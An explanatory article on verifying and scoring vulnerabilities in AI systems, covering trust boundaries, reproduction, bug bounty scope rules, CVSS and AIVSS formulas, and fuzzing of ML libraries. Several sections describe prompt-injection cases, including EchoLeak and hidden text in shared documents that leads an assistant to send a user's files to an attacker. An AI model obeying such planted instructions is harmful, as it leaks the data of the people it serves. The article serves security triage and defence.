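# Verifying the impact and reproducibility of vulnerabilities in AI systems

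## What testers have to establish about a reported flaw

A security vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to read or alter data without permission, or to keep other people from using the product. Like all software, AI systems have vulnerabilities, and outsiders report many of them to the company or project responsible. Someone there must then decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who has to act, a process security teams call triage. Triage relies on impact verification, in which a tester shows what an attacker gains from the flaw, and on reproduction, in which a tester follows the report's instructions to make the reported effect happen again.

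Triage has become a bottleneck. The CVE Program, which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, held a conference on AI in July 2026, and its *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that participants' workloads had risen sharply. Automated tools add to the workload. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scanned 50 widely used software projects and produced 510 working demonstrations of attacks. Its builders had time to select only 100 findings for manual review.

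### Where flaws occur

A machine learning system has several layers, which different people usually build, and a flaw can sit in any of them.

The lowest layer of an AI system is framework code, which includes libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch that do the arithmetic and turn pictures, sound and text into numbers. Its flaws are often old-fashioned memory errors. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) found valid JPEG images that crashed OpenCV, a popular computer vision library, and traced two of its flaws to corrupted memory.

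Some file formats for saving trained models can carry code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on a database of security reports from the company Protect AI. In January 2026, the database listed 16,977 models for code that runs on loading, backdoors, or hidden logic that runs in use. A listing alone does not establish what a file would do to a user's machine.

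vLLM is open-source serving software, which loads a model and answers requests from many users at once. Shakevsky and colleagues found flaws in vLLM and the related tools Ray, SGLang and LiteLLM that could let an attacker take over systems that train or run language models.

A model is a large set of learned numbers, so a flaw in it shows up in its behaviour rather than in a faulty line of code. The model may follow an instruction planted in a text it should only have summarised (prompt injection), recite private training data, or misread a subtly altered image. The application around the model, called an agent if it can act on its own, is the code that connects the model to mail, files and tools and limits what it may send out.

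Most reported flaws in AI systems seem to lie outside the model. The CVE Program's AI working group told the program's board this, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 security advisories on GitHub and finds mainly injection flaws and unsafe file loading, much as in conventional software. But advisories are meant to record code that someone can patch, so they would rarely include a weakness in a model's behaviour, however common it was.

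### From bug to exploit

A bug is any behaviour of a program that its makers did not intend. A finding is a suspected flaw that someone has reported but nobody has confirmed. CERT/CC is an American centre that coordinates between finders and vendors. Its *Report Validation* treats every report as an assertion whose main claims the receiver has to replicate. A report that is true but has no consequence for security is only a bug report.

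A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use against a product's security, and an exploit is the input or program that does so. A proof of concept is an input or program that demonstrates a flaw, but it need not exploit it. For example, a file that crashes an image reader demonstrates a memory error even if nobody finds a way to do more with it.

Shakevsky and colleagues build their system around the difference between a "proof of vulnerability" and a "proof of exploitability." The first is a test that violates a security property in isolation, for instance by triggering a memory-error detector. The second is an end-to-end test in which the attacker gains a capability against a deployed system. Many flaws that pass the isolated test fail the end-to-end one. The test program may run with privileges no attacker would have, the operating system may block the attack, or the bug may expose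 only a single stray byte.

A confirmed and published vulnerability usually receives a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2025-32711. Authorised organisations assign these identifiers, and many are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVSS, a standard formula, then scores its severity from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), cautions that this score does not measure risk.

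A severity score does not show that anyone has tested the flaw's impact. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, staff at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assume the worst case and score it 10.0. Two scorers can also rate the same flaw differently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave a score of 9.3 to CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, while NVD gave it 7.5.

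### An invented report

Suppose a company sells an office assistant, a language model that can read a user's documents and answer questions about them. Someone reports that a document shared from outside the company contains hidden text, and that when the user asks for a summary, the assistant sends the user's other files to an outside server. The only evidence is a screenshot of a message from the assistant that it has sent the files.

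The EchoLeak attack (CVE-2025-32711) began with an email from a stranger. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how Copilot's answer then included the address of an outside image. The user's program fetched the image automatically, which sent private data out without the user clicking anything. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* covers a case in which a document with white text in a 1-point font made Anthropic's assistant upload a user's file to the attacker's account.

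### Is it real, and does the attacker control the input?

Testers first have to establish whether the reported behaviour happened at all, since a team that skips this step can end up fixing things that were not broken. Language models make this harder because an assistant can output "I have sent the files" without having sent anything. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) gives the general rule that a crash, a timeout or a tool's success message does not establish that an attacker ran code. Some reports are also written by language models, which can convincingly describe flaws that do not exist. CERT/CC still advises analysts to presume that a report is credible and work towards disqualifying it, because wasting some effort on a bad report is better than turning away a good one.

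Once testers have confirmed that the behaviour is real, they still have to show that someone can cause it from outside. Raymond Chen, a long-serving Windows developer, collects reports that fail this test. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010) describes a report that a function crashes when a program passes it a pointer to garbage data. Unless some application passes the function data from an outsider, a program can only crash itself this way.

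Testers also have to establish what conditions a flaw requires. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an attacker could run code on a vLLM server by publishing a malicious model, but only if the server ran Python in its optimized mode. Python skips "assert" statements in that mode, and vLLM's security check was an assert statement. A tester who overlooked this condition would see the exploit fail on an ordinary installation and reject a real flaw. Leaving the condition out of the report would make the flaw look far more widespread than it was.

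Testers have to establish whether an outsider can give the office assistant a document to read. If the assistant reads only what the user wrote, an outsider cannot exploit the flaw.

### Does it cross a trust boundary?

A trust boundary is the line between what an attacker may legitimately control and what the system must protect. Unwelcome behaviour is a vulnerability only if it crosses that line. In a 2026 post under the same title, Chen describes a report that an attacker could switch off Windows security features by editing certain settings. Only an administrator can edit those settings, which exist to set security policy. He compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside. Such reports are common, and Chen had already published a similar post.

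Each project decides what counts as a vulnerability, so a tester has to read its documentation. TensorFlow's maintainers state that models are programs and that loading an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. A malicious model that runs code is therefore not a vulnerability in TensorFlow. The same outcome was a vulnerability in vLLM because users could turn off running code that comes with a model, and two of vLLM's files overrode that setting (OSV, *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59*, 2026). The flaw received a severity score of 8.8.

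One can object that this lets vendors exclude real flaws by definition. TensorFlow's maintainers, for example, do not count it as a vulnerability when one model brings down a server that several models share, even though the customers on that server lose service. Other projects do not say clearly what they count as a vulnerability. Shakevsky and colleagues found no precise threat models for the systems they tested, so they had language models infer the boundaries from the documentation. This is a weakness in their results, because where the inference is wrong, a valid demonstration shows something the maintainers never undertook to prevent.

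In the invented report, the boundary is fairly clear. An outsider may write anything in a document but may not use it to direct an assistant that acts with the user's access to files.

### What does the attacker gain?

CERT/CC asks of attackers, "What do they get that they didn't already have?" A triager who skips this question may rush out an emergency fix for a harmless crash or classify a takeover as a minor bug. The attacker's gain is usually one of three impacts.

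Code execution means the attacker makes the target machine run instructions they choose. It is more powerful than reading the machine's data or stopping its service, because an attacker who can run code can often do both.

Data leakage means that an attacker obtains information they are not entitled to. In a 2020 post, Chen discusses reports of a function that read past the end of its input and returned the stray data to its caller. The function ran in the caller's own process, so the data had come from the caller and nothing had leaked.

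Denial of service means that an attacker makes a system crash, hang or become too slow or costly for others to use. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44222* describes text prompts that vLLM wrongly treated as image markers. The software looked for images that didn't exist, and the worker process crashed. The tester has to establish whether such an attack affects other users, because crashing only one's own session harms nobody else. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes another vLLM flaw, which disrupts the service for every connected client.

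Wrong predictions are a fourth possible outcome, but they don't fit well with the other three. Stevens and colleagues listed them as an impact alongside code execution and denial of service, but did not list data leakage. Their testing tool altered a photograph until OpenCV no longer found the face in it, though the face was still clearly visible in other software. Three of their bugs, which allowed code execution or denial of service, received CVE identifiers. The bugs that only skewed results received none, and maintainers marked many of them as not worth fixing.

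The paper treats this as a failure to understand the threat. That seems right for the photograph, since the cause was an ordinary defect in how OpenCV drew the image. In general, though, the maintainers have a better case. Models make mistakes without any attacker, so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence of a flaw. The person who submitted the image was allowed to submit it. The harm also depends on what people do with the answer. A missed face matters at a guarded door but hardly at all in a photo album. NVIDIA argues that such model failures look like vulnerabilities but do not meet the CVE definition. Microsoft avoids the dispute by rating a manipulated input according to what the attacker achieves with it, such as access to another user's data.

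### Does it happen again for someone else?

If only the reporter has seen an effect, it may come from a quirk of the reporter's machine, or the reporter may have misread the result or made it up. A vendor who cannot reproduce the effect also cannot tell whether a fix has stopped it. Even a program that runs and signals success may be weak evidence of a flaw. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) found that in 11 of the 17 cases where an automatic test judged an exploit successful, the test gave the same result on the repaired software.

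Flaws in language models can also be hard to reproduce because the same prompt can lead to different answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Changes to the model, its standing instructions or the earlier conversation shift those probabilities, often without the user's knowledge. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when an attack does not work for the Google staff checking a report, they cannot know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the effect appears about once in a hundred tries.

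### What a screenshot proves

CERT/CC says that in easy cases a screenshot is enough to judge a report likely accurate, but that images should support a written account, not replace it. Brown and Jaycox sometimes could not reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. The office-assistant report has only one image, so testers still have to establish nearly everything about the flaw.

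| Question | What the reporter has shown | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour real? | A message about sent files appeared on a screen once, if the image is genuine | Whether the assistant sent anything |
| Does the attacker control the input? | Nothing | Whether the document caused the message, or something the reporter typed |
| Does it cross a trust boundary? | Nothing | Whether the document's author lacked access to the files |
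| What does the attacker gain? | Nothing beyond the assistant's own statement | Whether real file contents reached a server the attacker can read |
| Does it happen again? | One occurrence at most | How often it happens, and with which version and settings |

The reporter may still be right, but the triager has to ask for more detail. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns against labels such as "the model was fooled" and lists what a finding should contain instead, including the attacker's capability, the behaviour the attacker induced, the harm and the conditions for reproducing it. For the office assistant, the report would include a copy of the document, the account that shared it, the exact request the user typed, the product version, the number of attempts and successes, and the outside server's log of what it received.

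## Published rules for what counts as a vulnerability

Once a report contains that kind of detail, a triager compares it with written rules. These rules differ widely between companies and projects, so one vendor could give the office assistant report a high rating while another rejects it on the same evidence.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a table of vulnerability types in AI systems, with severities from Low to Critical. Its security staff use the table as a guideline and also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

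The rating for prompt injection, as for subtly altered inputs, depends on what the attacker achieves, not on how clever the trick was or how strangely the model behaved. An attack that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim must first do something, such as click a link. Influencing only what the model writes is the least serious of the three impacts in the table.

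Another part of the table covers attacks that infer hidden information from a model's answers. Working out whether a particular record was in the training data is Moderate if that data is confidential and Low otherwise. Reconstructing a confidential record is Important, and copying a confidential model by querying it is Critical. These attacks count only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy," for which Microsoft gives no figure. Some such condition is necessary because guessing sometimes works. If half of the records in a test came from the training data, an attacker who always answers "yes" is right half the time. Outside testers usually don't know how Microsoft classifies the data, so they can demonstrate an attack without being able to establish its severity.

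Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything, as a vulnerability. This rule is reasonable if developers assume that users may see those instructions, but it would be a poor one for a product whose developers had put a password in them.

The table grew out of a much looser document, a supplement that Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote to Microsoft's guide for triaging ordinary software flaws. The supplement described nine threats, including poisoned training data and coloured light that makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign, but not prompt injection. It gave no severities.

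In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added severity ratings and introduced a category called "command injection." To qualify, injected text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for instance by making it perform a completely different task. Severity then depended on how the product used the manipulated answer, and an answer that only the attacker saw was out of scope. The current definition of prompt injection requires a specific security impact, so showing only that the model changed task makes a weaker case than it did in 2023. The 2023 version also listed system prompt extraction as a vulnerability type and had a category for tampering with a model during training, both of which are absent from the current table.

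### Three ratings of the office-assistant report

Suppose the office assistant is a Microsoft product. A triager who has only the screenshot cannot rate the report, because the screenshot does not show that the document caused anything.

Suppose the reporter then supplies the document. A tester shares it from an outside account, asks for a summary and gets the message about sent files. The tester deletes the hidden text, asks again and gets an ordinary summary. This second run is a negative control, a test with a harmless input that should not produce the effect. The two runs show that the document's author can steer what the assistant writes. They don't justify a rating of Important or Critical, because nobody has shown that the assistant sent any files.

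Finally, the tester puts a made-up code word in a test user's private file, asks for the summary again and finds the code word in the outside server's log. An outsider has obtained another user's data, so the flaw is at least Important.

Whether the vulnerability is Critical or Important depends on what counts as user interaction. Microsoft's example is a click, but here the user typed an ordinary request into a product designed to receive such requests. EchoLeak also took effect when Copilot answered a user, and Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3, which is in the critical range. A cautious triager would probably choose Important, since the victim has to ask about this particular document. The case for Critical would be much stronger if the assistant also read the document while answering an unrelated question.

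The tester has not yet counted how often the attack works. Microsoft's table sets no minimum success rate, so an attack that succeeds five times in twenty could still be rated Important, depending on how easy the staff judge it to exploit.

### Reproduction thresholds and excluded attacks

OpenAI sets a minimum reproduction rate for one category of report in its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme pays outsiders for reports of abuse and safety risks, including ones that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The category covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time", so an attack that worked in five of twenty attempts would not qualify, however sensitive the stolen files were.

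The announcement gives no minimum number of attempts, so one success in two tries would satisfy its wording. Whether 50% is a sensible threshold depends on how easily an attacker can try again, which a later section discusses. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm" and sets no percentage. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the company pays up to $7,500 for a severe problem that the reporter can reproduce consistently, and also wants the reporter to recommend a fix.

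OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse. The company gives the example of a model that uses rude language or returns information anyone could find with a search engine. It does run private programmes for some jailbreaks, such as those that produce dangerous biological information.

Google's rules list more exclusions. Google (2023) published reward criteria for bugs in its AI products in October 2023 and later set up a separate AI programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Google excludes them because it considers a reward programme the wrong format for content problems, which users can report within each product.

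Yet Google does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. An attacker could do either by prompt injection. The most sensible reading is that Google pays for the resulting harm rather than the injection itself, which is close to Microsoft's position. A reporter who titled the office-assistant finding "prompt injection" and showed only the changed summary would get nothing. To have a claim, they would need to show the code word in the server log.

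Google's rewards also depend on the product. Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini, and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio. The reward partly reflects how much Google cares about the product, so it is not an exact measure of what the attacker gained.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys many of the reports that these companies turn away, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, $2,500 for an escape from the sandbox where a model runs code, and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. It lists a price of $100 for system prompt extraction but marks it as not applicable for each model listed.

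The difference in scope comes from different ideas of a security boundary. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* defines a boundary as any rule or assumption about what an AI system should never do. A model that answers a request it should have refused has therefore crossed a boundary, even if this affects only the user who asked. Under Microsoft's 2023 rules, a manipulated answer that reached only the attacker was out of scope.

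0DIN measures jailbreaks with a set of standard tests. One asks the model to reproduce a passage from the first Harry Potter book and requires an 80% overlap with the original text to pass. Tests for dangerous recipes look for particular ingredients and conditions, with a pass mark of 70%, and give no credit for ingredients mentioned in a refusal. These percentages measure how complete a single answer is, whereas OpenAI's 50% measures how often an attack works. A jailbreak could therefore pass 0DIN's test even if it succeeded only once.

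### How many vendors have such rules

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google are unusual in having detailed rules. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found no published way to report a flaw for 96 of them (36%). Of the 168 that had one, only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

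The researchers then recorded which kinds of AI flaw the policies accepted or excluded. These are some of the counts:

| Type of flaw, as the policies name it | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
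| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept flaws described by their effect on security and are much less willing to accept those described as bad output. The samples are small, though. The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection comes from 14 policies, and most of the 264 companies are not in the table. The categories also overlap. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant send out files is prompt injection, data leakage and unauthorised access at once, so whether a vendor accepts the report may depend on which category the reporter chooses.

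Piao and colleagues found that when vendors explained their exclusions, they most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact, which came up eight times. Vendors cited expected behaviour seven times and a lack of reproducibility five times. Meta, for example, excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced," but unlike OpenAI, it doesn't give a figure.

A company whose policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, is one of 115 companies the researchers classed as "silent", but it had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The sample leaves out many smaller firms that simply add a chatbot to an existing product. The researchers suspect that few of those firms have AI rules, so the share for all companies that use AI may well be lower than 18%.

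Of 33 programmes with public reward information, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional ones, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than its maximum reward for a conventional one.

### TensorFlow's rule that models are programs

Unlike a company that runs its own service, an open-source project doesn't control how other people use its code. TensorFlow's maintainers therefore list the uses they consider safe, and they count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it causes harm in one of those uses.

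TensorFlow's maintainers do not list loading an untrusted model as a vulnerability, since they treat models as programs. Each model is a graph of operations that TensorFlow carries out. Users who must run an untrusted model should do so in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

TensorFlow's maintainers apply the same approach to input files. They consider PNG, BMP and GIF images, WAV audio, CSV tables and a few other formats safe to accept from untrusted sources, and they advise using a sandbox for everything else. JPEG is not among the safe formats, so a memory error that an attacker can trigger only with a JPEG is not a vulnerability in TensorFlow, while the same error in the PNG code could be.

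These rules also determine what evidence a reporter needs. Memory corruption inside one of TensorFlow's operations counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless model of the kind people use in production. The maintainers ask for a demonstration against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company, so a crash in a model the reporter wrote for the test is not enough. The reporter also has to explain who could carry out the attack and what they would gain.

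For similar reasons, the maintainers don't count a model that brings down a shared server as a vulnerability. Models can exhaust a machine's resources in many ways, and operators can protect themselves with rate limits, access controls and monitors that restart a broken server.

This position is reasonable because a model that repeats a large calculation forever is a valid program, and TensorFlow cannot reliably tell it from one that needs a long time to finish. If every such model counted as a vulnerability, the maintainers would keep receiving reports of problems they could not fix. The operator knows how much memory and time each customer has paid for and can enforce a limit from outside TensorFlow.

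The case against a policy that treats models as programs is that the protections it suggests don't always stop an attack. A rate limit restricts how many requests a customer sends, which does little if one request can crash the server. Access controls keep out strangers, but the attacker may be a paying customer. A monitor can restart the server, but by then other customers have lost their work, and the attacker can crash it again. Many users also think of a model as data, like a photograph or a spreadsheet, and will never read the policy.

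The maintainers' argument is strong for models that use up resources through ordinary calculation. It is weaker for crashes caused by a plain mistake in TensorFlow's code, because the maintainers can fix the mistake. They have fixed such mistakes in cases their policy seems to exclude, and some of those fixes have severity scores.

### Scoring a TensorFlow crash

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3100* (2026) describes such a crash. An attacker alters a saved model so that TensorFlow cannot work out the size of a piece of data. One function then runs a check that aborts the whole program, whereas a related function would have let the program report the error and keep running. OSV listed the flaw in July 2026 with a CVSS score of 6.5, although TensorFlow 2.8.0 had already fixed it.

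To calculate a score, an analyst chooses a value for each of several properties, and the standard turns each value into a number. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, it is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

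C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. AV is the attack vector, meaning whether the attacker works over a network or needs access to the machine itself. AC is the complexity of the attack, PR is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and UI is whether another person has to take part. The score is zero if Impact is zero.

The TensorFlow crash doesn't expose or alter data, so C and I are 0. It stops the program, and the standard sets A at 0.56 for that. Impact is therefore 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.

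OSV's score is for a simple attack over a network (AV = 0.85, AC = 0.77) by someone with an ordinary account (PR = 0.62), with no action needed from any other user (UI = 0.85). Exploitability is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835. Adding the impact score gives 6.430, which CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, 6.5.

If the attacker needs no account, PR rises to 0.85 and the other inputs stay the same. Exploitability becomes 3.887, the sum becomes 7.482 and the score becomes 7.5, which moves the flaw from medium to high severity.

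| Who can supply the altered model | AV | PR | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anyone who can reach the server | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.887 | 7.5 |
| Customers with an ordinary account on the server | 0.85 | 0.62 | 2.835 | 6.5 |
| People with an ordinary account on the machine itself | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.835 | 5.5 |

The crash is the same in each row. A tester who loads the altered file and sees TensorFlow abort learns that the file stops the program, but not who can deliver such a file. That depends on the server someone has built around TensorFlow. One company may let anyone upload a model, while another loads only models its own staff trained.

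Published scores for TensorFlow vary in the same way. vuln.today's *Tensorflow*, a list of the library's CVEs, includes many denial-of-service flaws from September 2022 with a score of 7.5 and no authentication required. Many similar flaws from May 2022 have a score of 5.5. The flaws are not all the same, but the difference in scores may partly reflect what the analysts assumed about deployment.

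The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, advises analysts that a flaw in how software reads a document should normally be scored as a local attack, even if the document came from a website. A saved model that a user downloads and opens is much like such a document. The attacker then needs no account but does need the user's help, so PR becomes 0.85 and UI becomes 0.62. Their product is unchanged, and the score is again 5.5.

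If an attack works only in a particular configuration, analysts should assume that configuration, provided it is reasonable. FIRST's example of an unreasonable configuration is a non-default setting that the vendor says never to use. It is debatable whether running a server that loads strangers' models without a sandbox is also unreasonable. TensorFlow's maintainers advise against it, but a company whose business is running customers' models may consider it normal.

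FIRST also tells analysts to count only what the attacker gains from the flaw. If, as TensorFlow's policy implies, anyone who supplies a model can already run code on the machine, they could stop the program without the bug. Taken literally, FIRST's rule then makes Impact zero and the score 0, because the crash gives the attacker nothing new. The same crash can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 7.5, depending on which defensible assumption the analyst makes. The score helps someone decide what to patch only if that assumption matches their system.

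CVSS lets an analyst account for doubtful evidence by multiplying the base score by a factor for confidence in the report. Version 3.1 sets this factor at 0.92 when the cause is unknown or accounts of the flaw conflict, which fits an intermittent crash that nobody can reproduce. However, this lowers a score of 7.5 only to 6.9, and leaving the field blank gives the same score as marking the flaw confirmed.

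Exploits that work only some of the time are also hard to score. Attack complexity has only two values, low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside their control. Changing low to high would reduce the 7.5 to 5.9. There is no field for a reproduction rate, so a hidden instruction that works once in twenty attempts might count as a high-complexity attack, even though sending twenty emails is easy.

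### A scoring scheme for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used software security guides, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), an extension of CVSS for agents. It is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act on its own. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

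An assessor using OWASP's scheme starts with a CVSS score, which has to come from version 4.0 of that standard. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten characteristics, such as whether it acts without human approval, which tools it can use and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The formula uses these points to close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (points ÷ 10) × T] × M

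T depends on how far anyone has developed an exploit. It is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for an agent with weak protections or none and falls to 0.67 for one with strong, tested protections.

Suppose a flaw in the office assistant has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the assistant gets five points. With a proof of concept, the score is 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.94, or 7.9 after rounding. If the flaw were only theoretical, the score would be 7.0. Strong protections would reduce the 7.94 to 5.3, which is below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor.

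Most of the increase from a CVSS score to an AIVSS score comes from the agent's design, not from anything the tester did to the flaw. OWASP acknowledges this with an example in which a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1. It advises restricting the agent in such cases, because patching the original flaw would not reduce the risk much. This advice is useful to the company that runs the agent, but a triager who sees only the 7.1 could easily think someone had demonstrated a serious attack.

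One of the ten characteristics is unpredictability. An agent whose actions vary widely for the same input gets a full point, which adds about 0.4 to the score in the example above. OpenAI's rule has the opposite effect, since an agent that obeys a hidden instruction unpredictably may fall below the 50% threshold. Both approaches are defensible, because unpredictable behaviour makes an agent harder to secure but also makes any particular attack on it less reliable.

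OWASP describes the lower limit of 0.67 for protections as provisional until organisations report how well their protections work. It also warns assessors not to average scores or give much weight to small differences between them. The default settings need the same caution because, unless the assessor chooses otherwise, the formula assumes that a proof of concept exists and that the agent has no effective protection. An untested report about the office assistant would therefore start at 7.9, compared with 8.0 for an attack already under way.

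## Fuzzing experiments: from a crash to a security impact

Many of the framework crashes that receive CVEs and severity scores come from fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it fail. Anyone with the same software can usually repeat such a failure, so a fuzzing result is much firmer evidence than a screenshot. But a crash shows only that the program stopped. A tester still has to find out why, and whether an outsider could cause the same crash, or something worse, in a product that people use.

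### How a fuzzer finds crashes

The simplest fuzzers take a valid input, such as a photograph, change some of its bytes at random and run the target program on the result. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches. If a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over millions of runs, the inputs reach deeper into the program.

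Framework functions are hard to fuzz because they take tensors as input, which are arrays of numbers with a data type, a number of dimensions and a size along each dimension. Random bytes rarely form a valid tensor, so most functions reject them at once. Testers therefore write a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into acceptable arguments and calls the function.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) present FlashFuzz, a system that used a language model to write harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. One harness divides the first input byte by 12 and uses the remainder to select one of 12 data types. A byte of 19 leaves a remainder of 7, so the harness produces a tensor of 32-bit floating-point numbers. If the fuzzer changes the byte to 20, the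 harness produces a tensor of small integers. FlashFuzz found that PyTorch's remainder function crashes when it receives a particular large negative number, and PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug.

### From a crash to a confirmed impact

A tester first replays the input that caused the crash. Fuzzers often run many tests inside one process to save time, so a crash may come from damage an earlier test left. It may also come from a mistake in the harness. Qin and colleagues rerun the harness on each crashing input and check the error message and the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program stopped.

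The tester then shrinks the input by removing parts of it as long as the program still crashes. A single value in a tensor of thousands may cause the crash, and a maintainer can find the cause much faster if the others are gone.

Thousands of crashing inputs can trigger the same flaw, so the tester has to group duplicates, usually by comparing stack traces. Stevens and colleagues collected 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV but reported only two memory errors in it.

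A crash does not show what kind of error caused it. A program that writes outside its own memory may keep running and fail later in unrelated code, or not fail at all. Testers therefore repeat the run with a sanitizer, a build of the program that checks each memory access and stops at the first illegal one. The sanitizer's output shows whether the program was reading or writing and at what address.

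The severity of a crash depends heavily on the memory error that caused it. Many crashes happen because a program follows a null pointer, an empty reference to address zero. The operating system stops the program, and normally nothing else happens. A write to an address the attacker chooses is much more serious, because it may let the attacker take control of the program or change its data. Even for such a write, the sanitizer shows only that the error exists. The ordinary build lacks the sanitizer's checks and may behave differently after the error.

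The tester next looks for a public interface that reaches the faulty code, because a harness can call internal functions that users cannot call. Finally, the tester checks whether an attacker controls the values that reach the interface. This step depends on the product built around the framework, so someone who tests only the framework cannot complete it.

Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes on each potential bug, even though they used a language model to help translate crashing inputs into Python.

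### Steered fuzzing

Ordinary fuzzers detect crashes, but a flaw in machine learning software may instead cause a wrong answer. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues introduced steered fuzzing, which turns such wrong answers into crashes.

The researchers made two changes to OpenCV's face detection program. The first made the program exit normally if it crashed while reading an image, so that the fuzzer would ignore real crashes. The second made it crash deliberately, by writing to an invalid address, if the detection step found no face. The researchers then gave the fuzzer a head-and-shoulders photograph. After 10.1 million altered versions, the fuzzer had produced an image that OpenCV drew incorrectly and in which it found no face. The method produced such images in all five trials.

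The project found seven bugs in four pieces of software: OpenCV; scikit-learn, a general machine learning library; Malheur, which groups malicious programs by behaviour; and libarchive, which Malheur uses to open compressed files. The project found the scikit-learn bug by reading the source code, because the fuzzer did not work with Python.

| Flaw | Claimed impact | CVE | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
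| OpenCV: memory corruption | Code execution | CVE-2016-1516 | Crashing images, and attacks on similar flaws elsewhere |
| OpenCV: memory corruption | Denial of service | CVE-2016-1517 | Crashing images |
| OpenCV: faulty drawing of some JPEGs | Missed face | None | Altered photographs from five out of five trials |
| libarchive: memory corruption | Code execution | CVE-2016-1541 | A corrupted archive that triggers the flaw |
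| Malheur: missing bounds check | Wrong grouping | None | A corrupted archive that overwrites Malheur's data |
| Malheur: loss of precision | Wrong grouping | None | No successful exploit |
| scikit-learn: loss of precision | Wrong predictions | None | A program in which very large numbers change the trained model |

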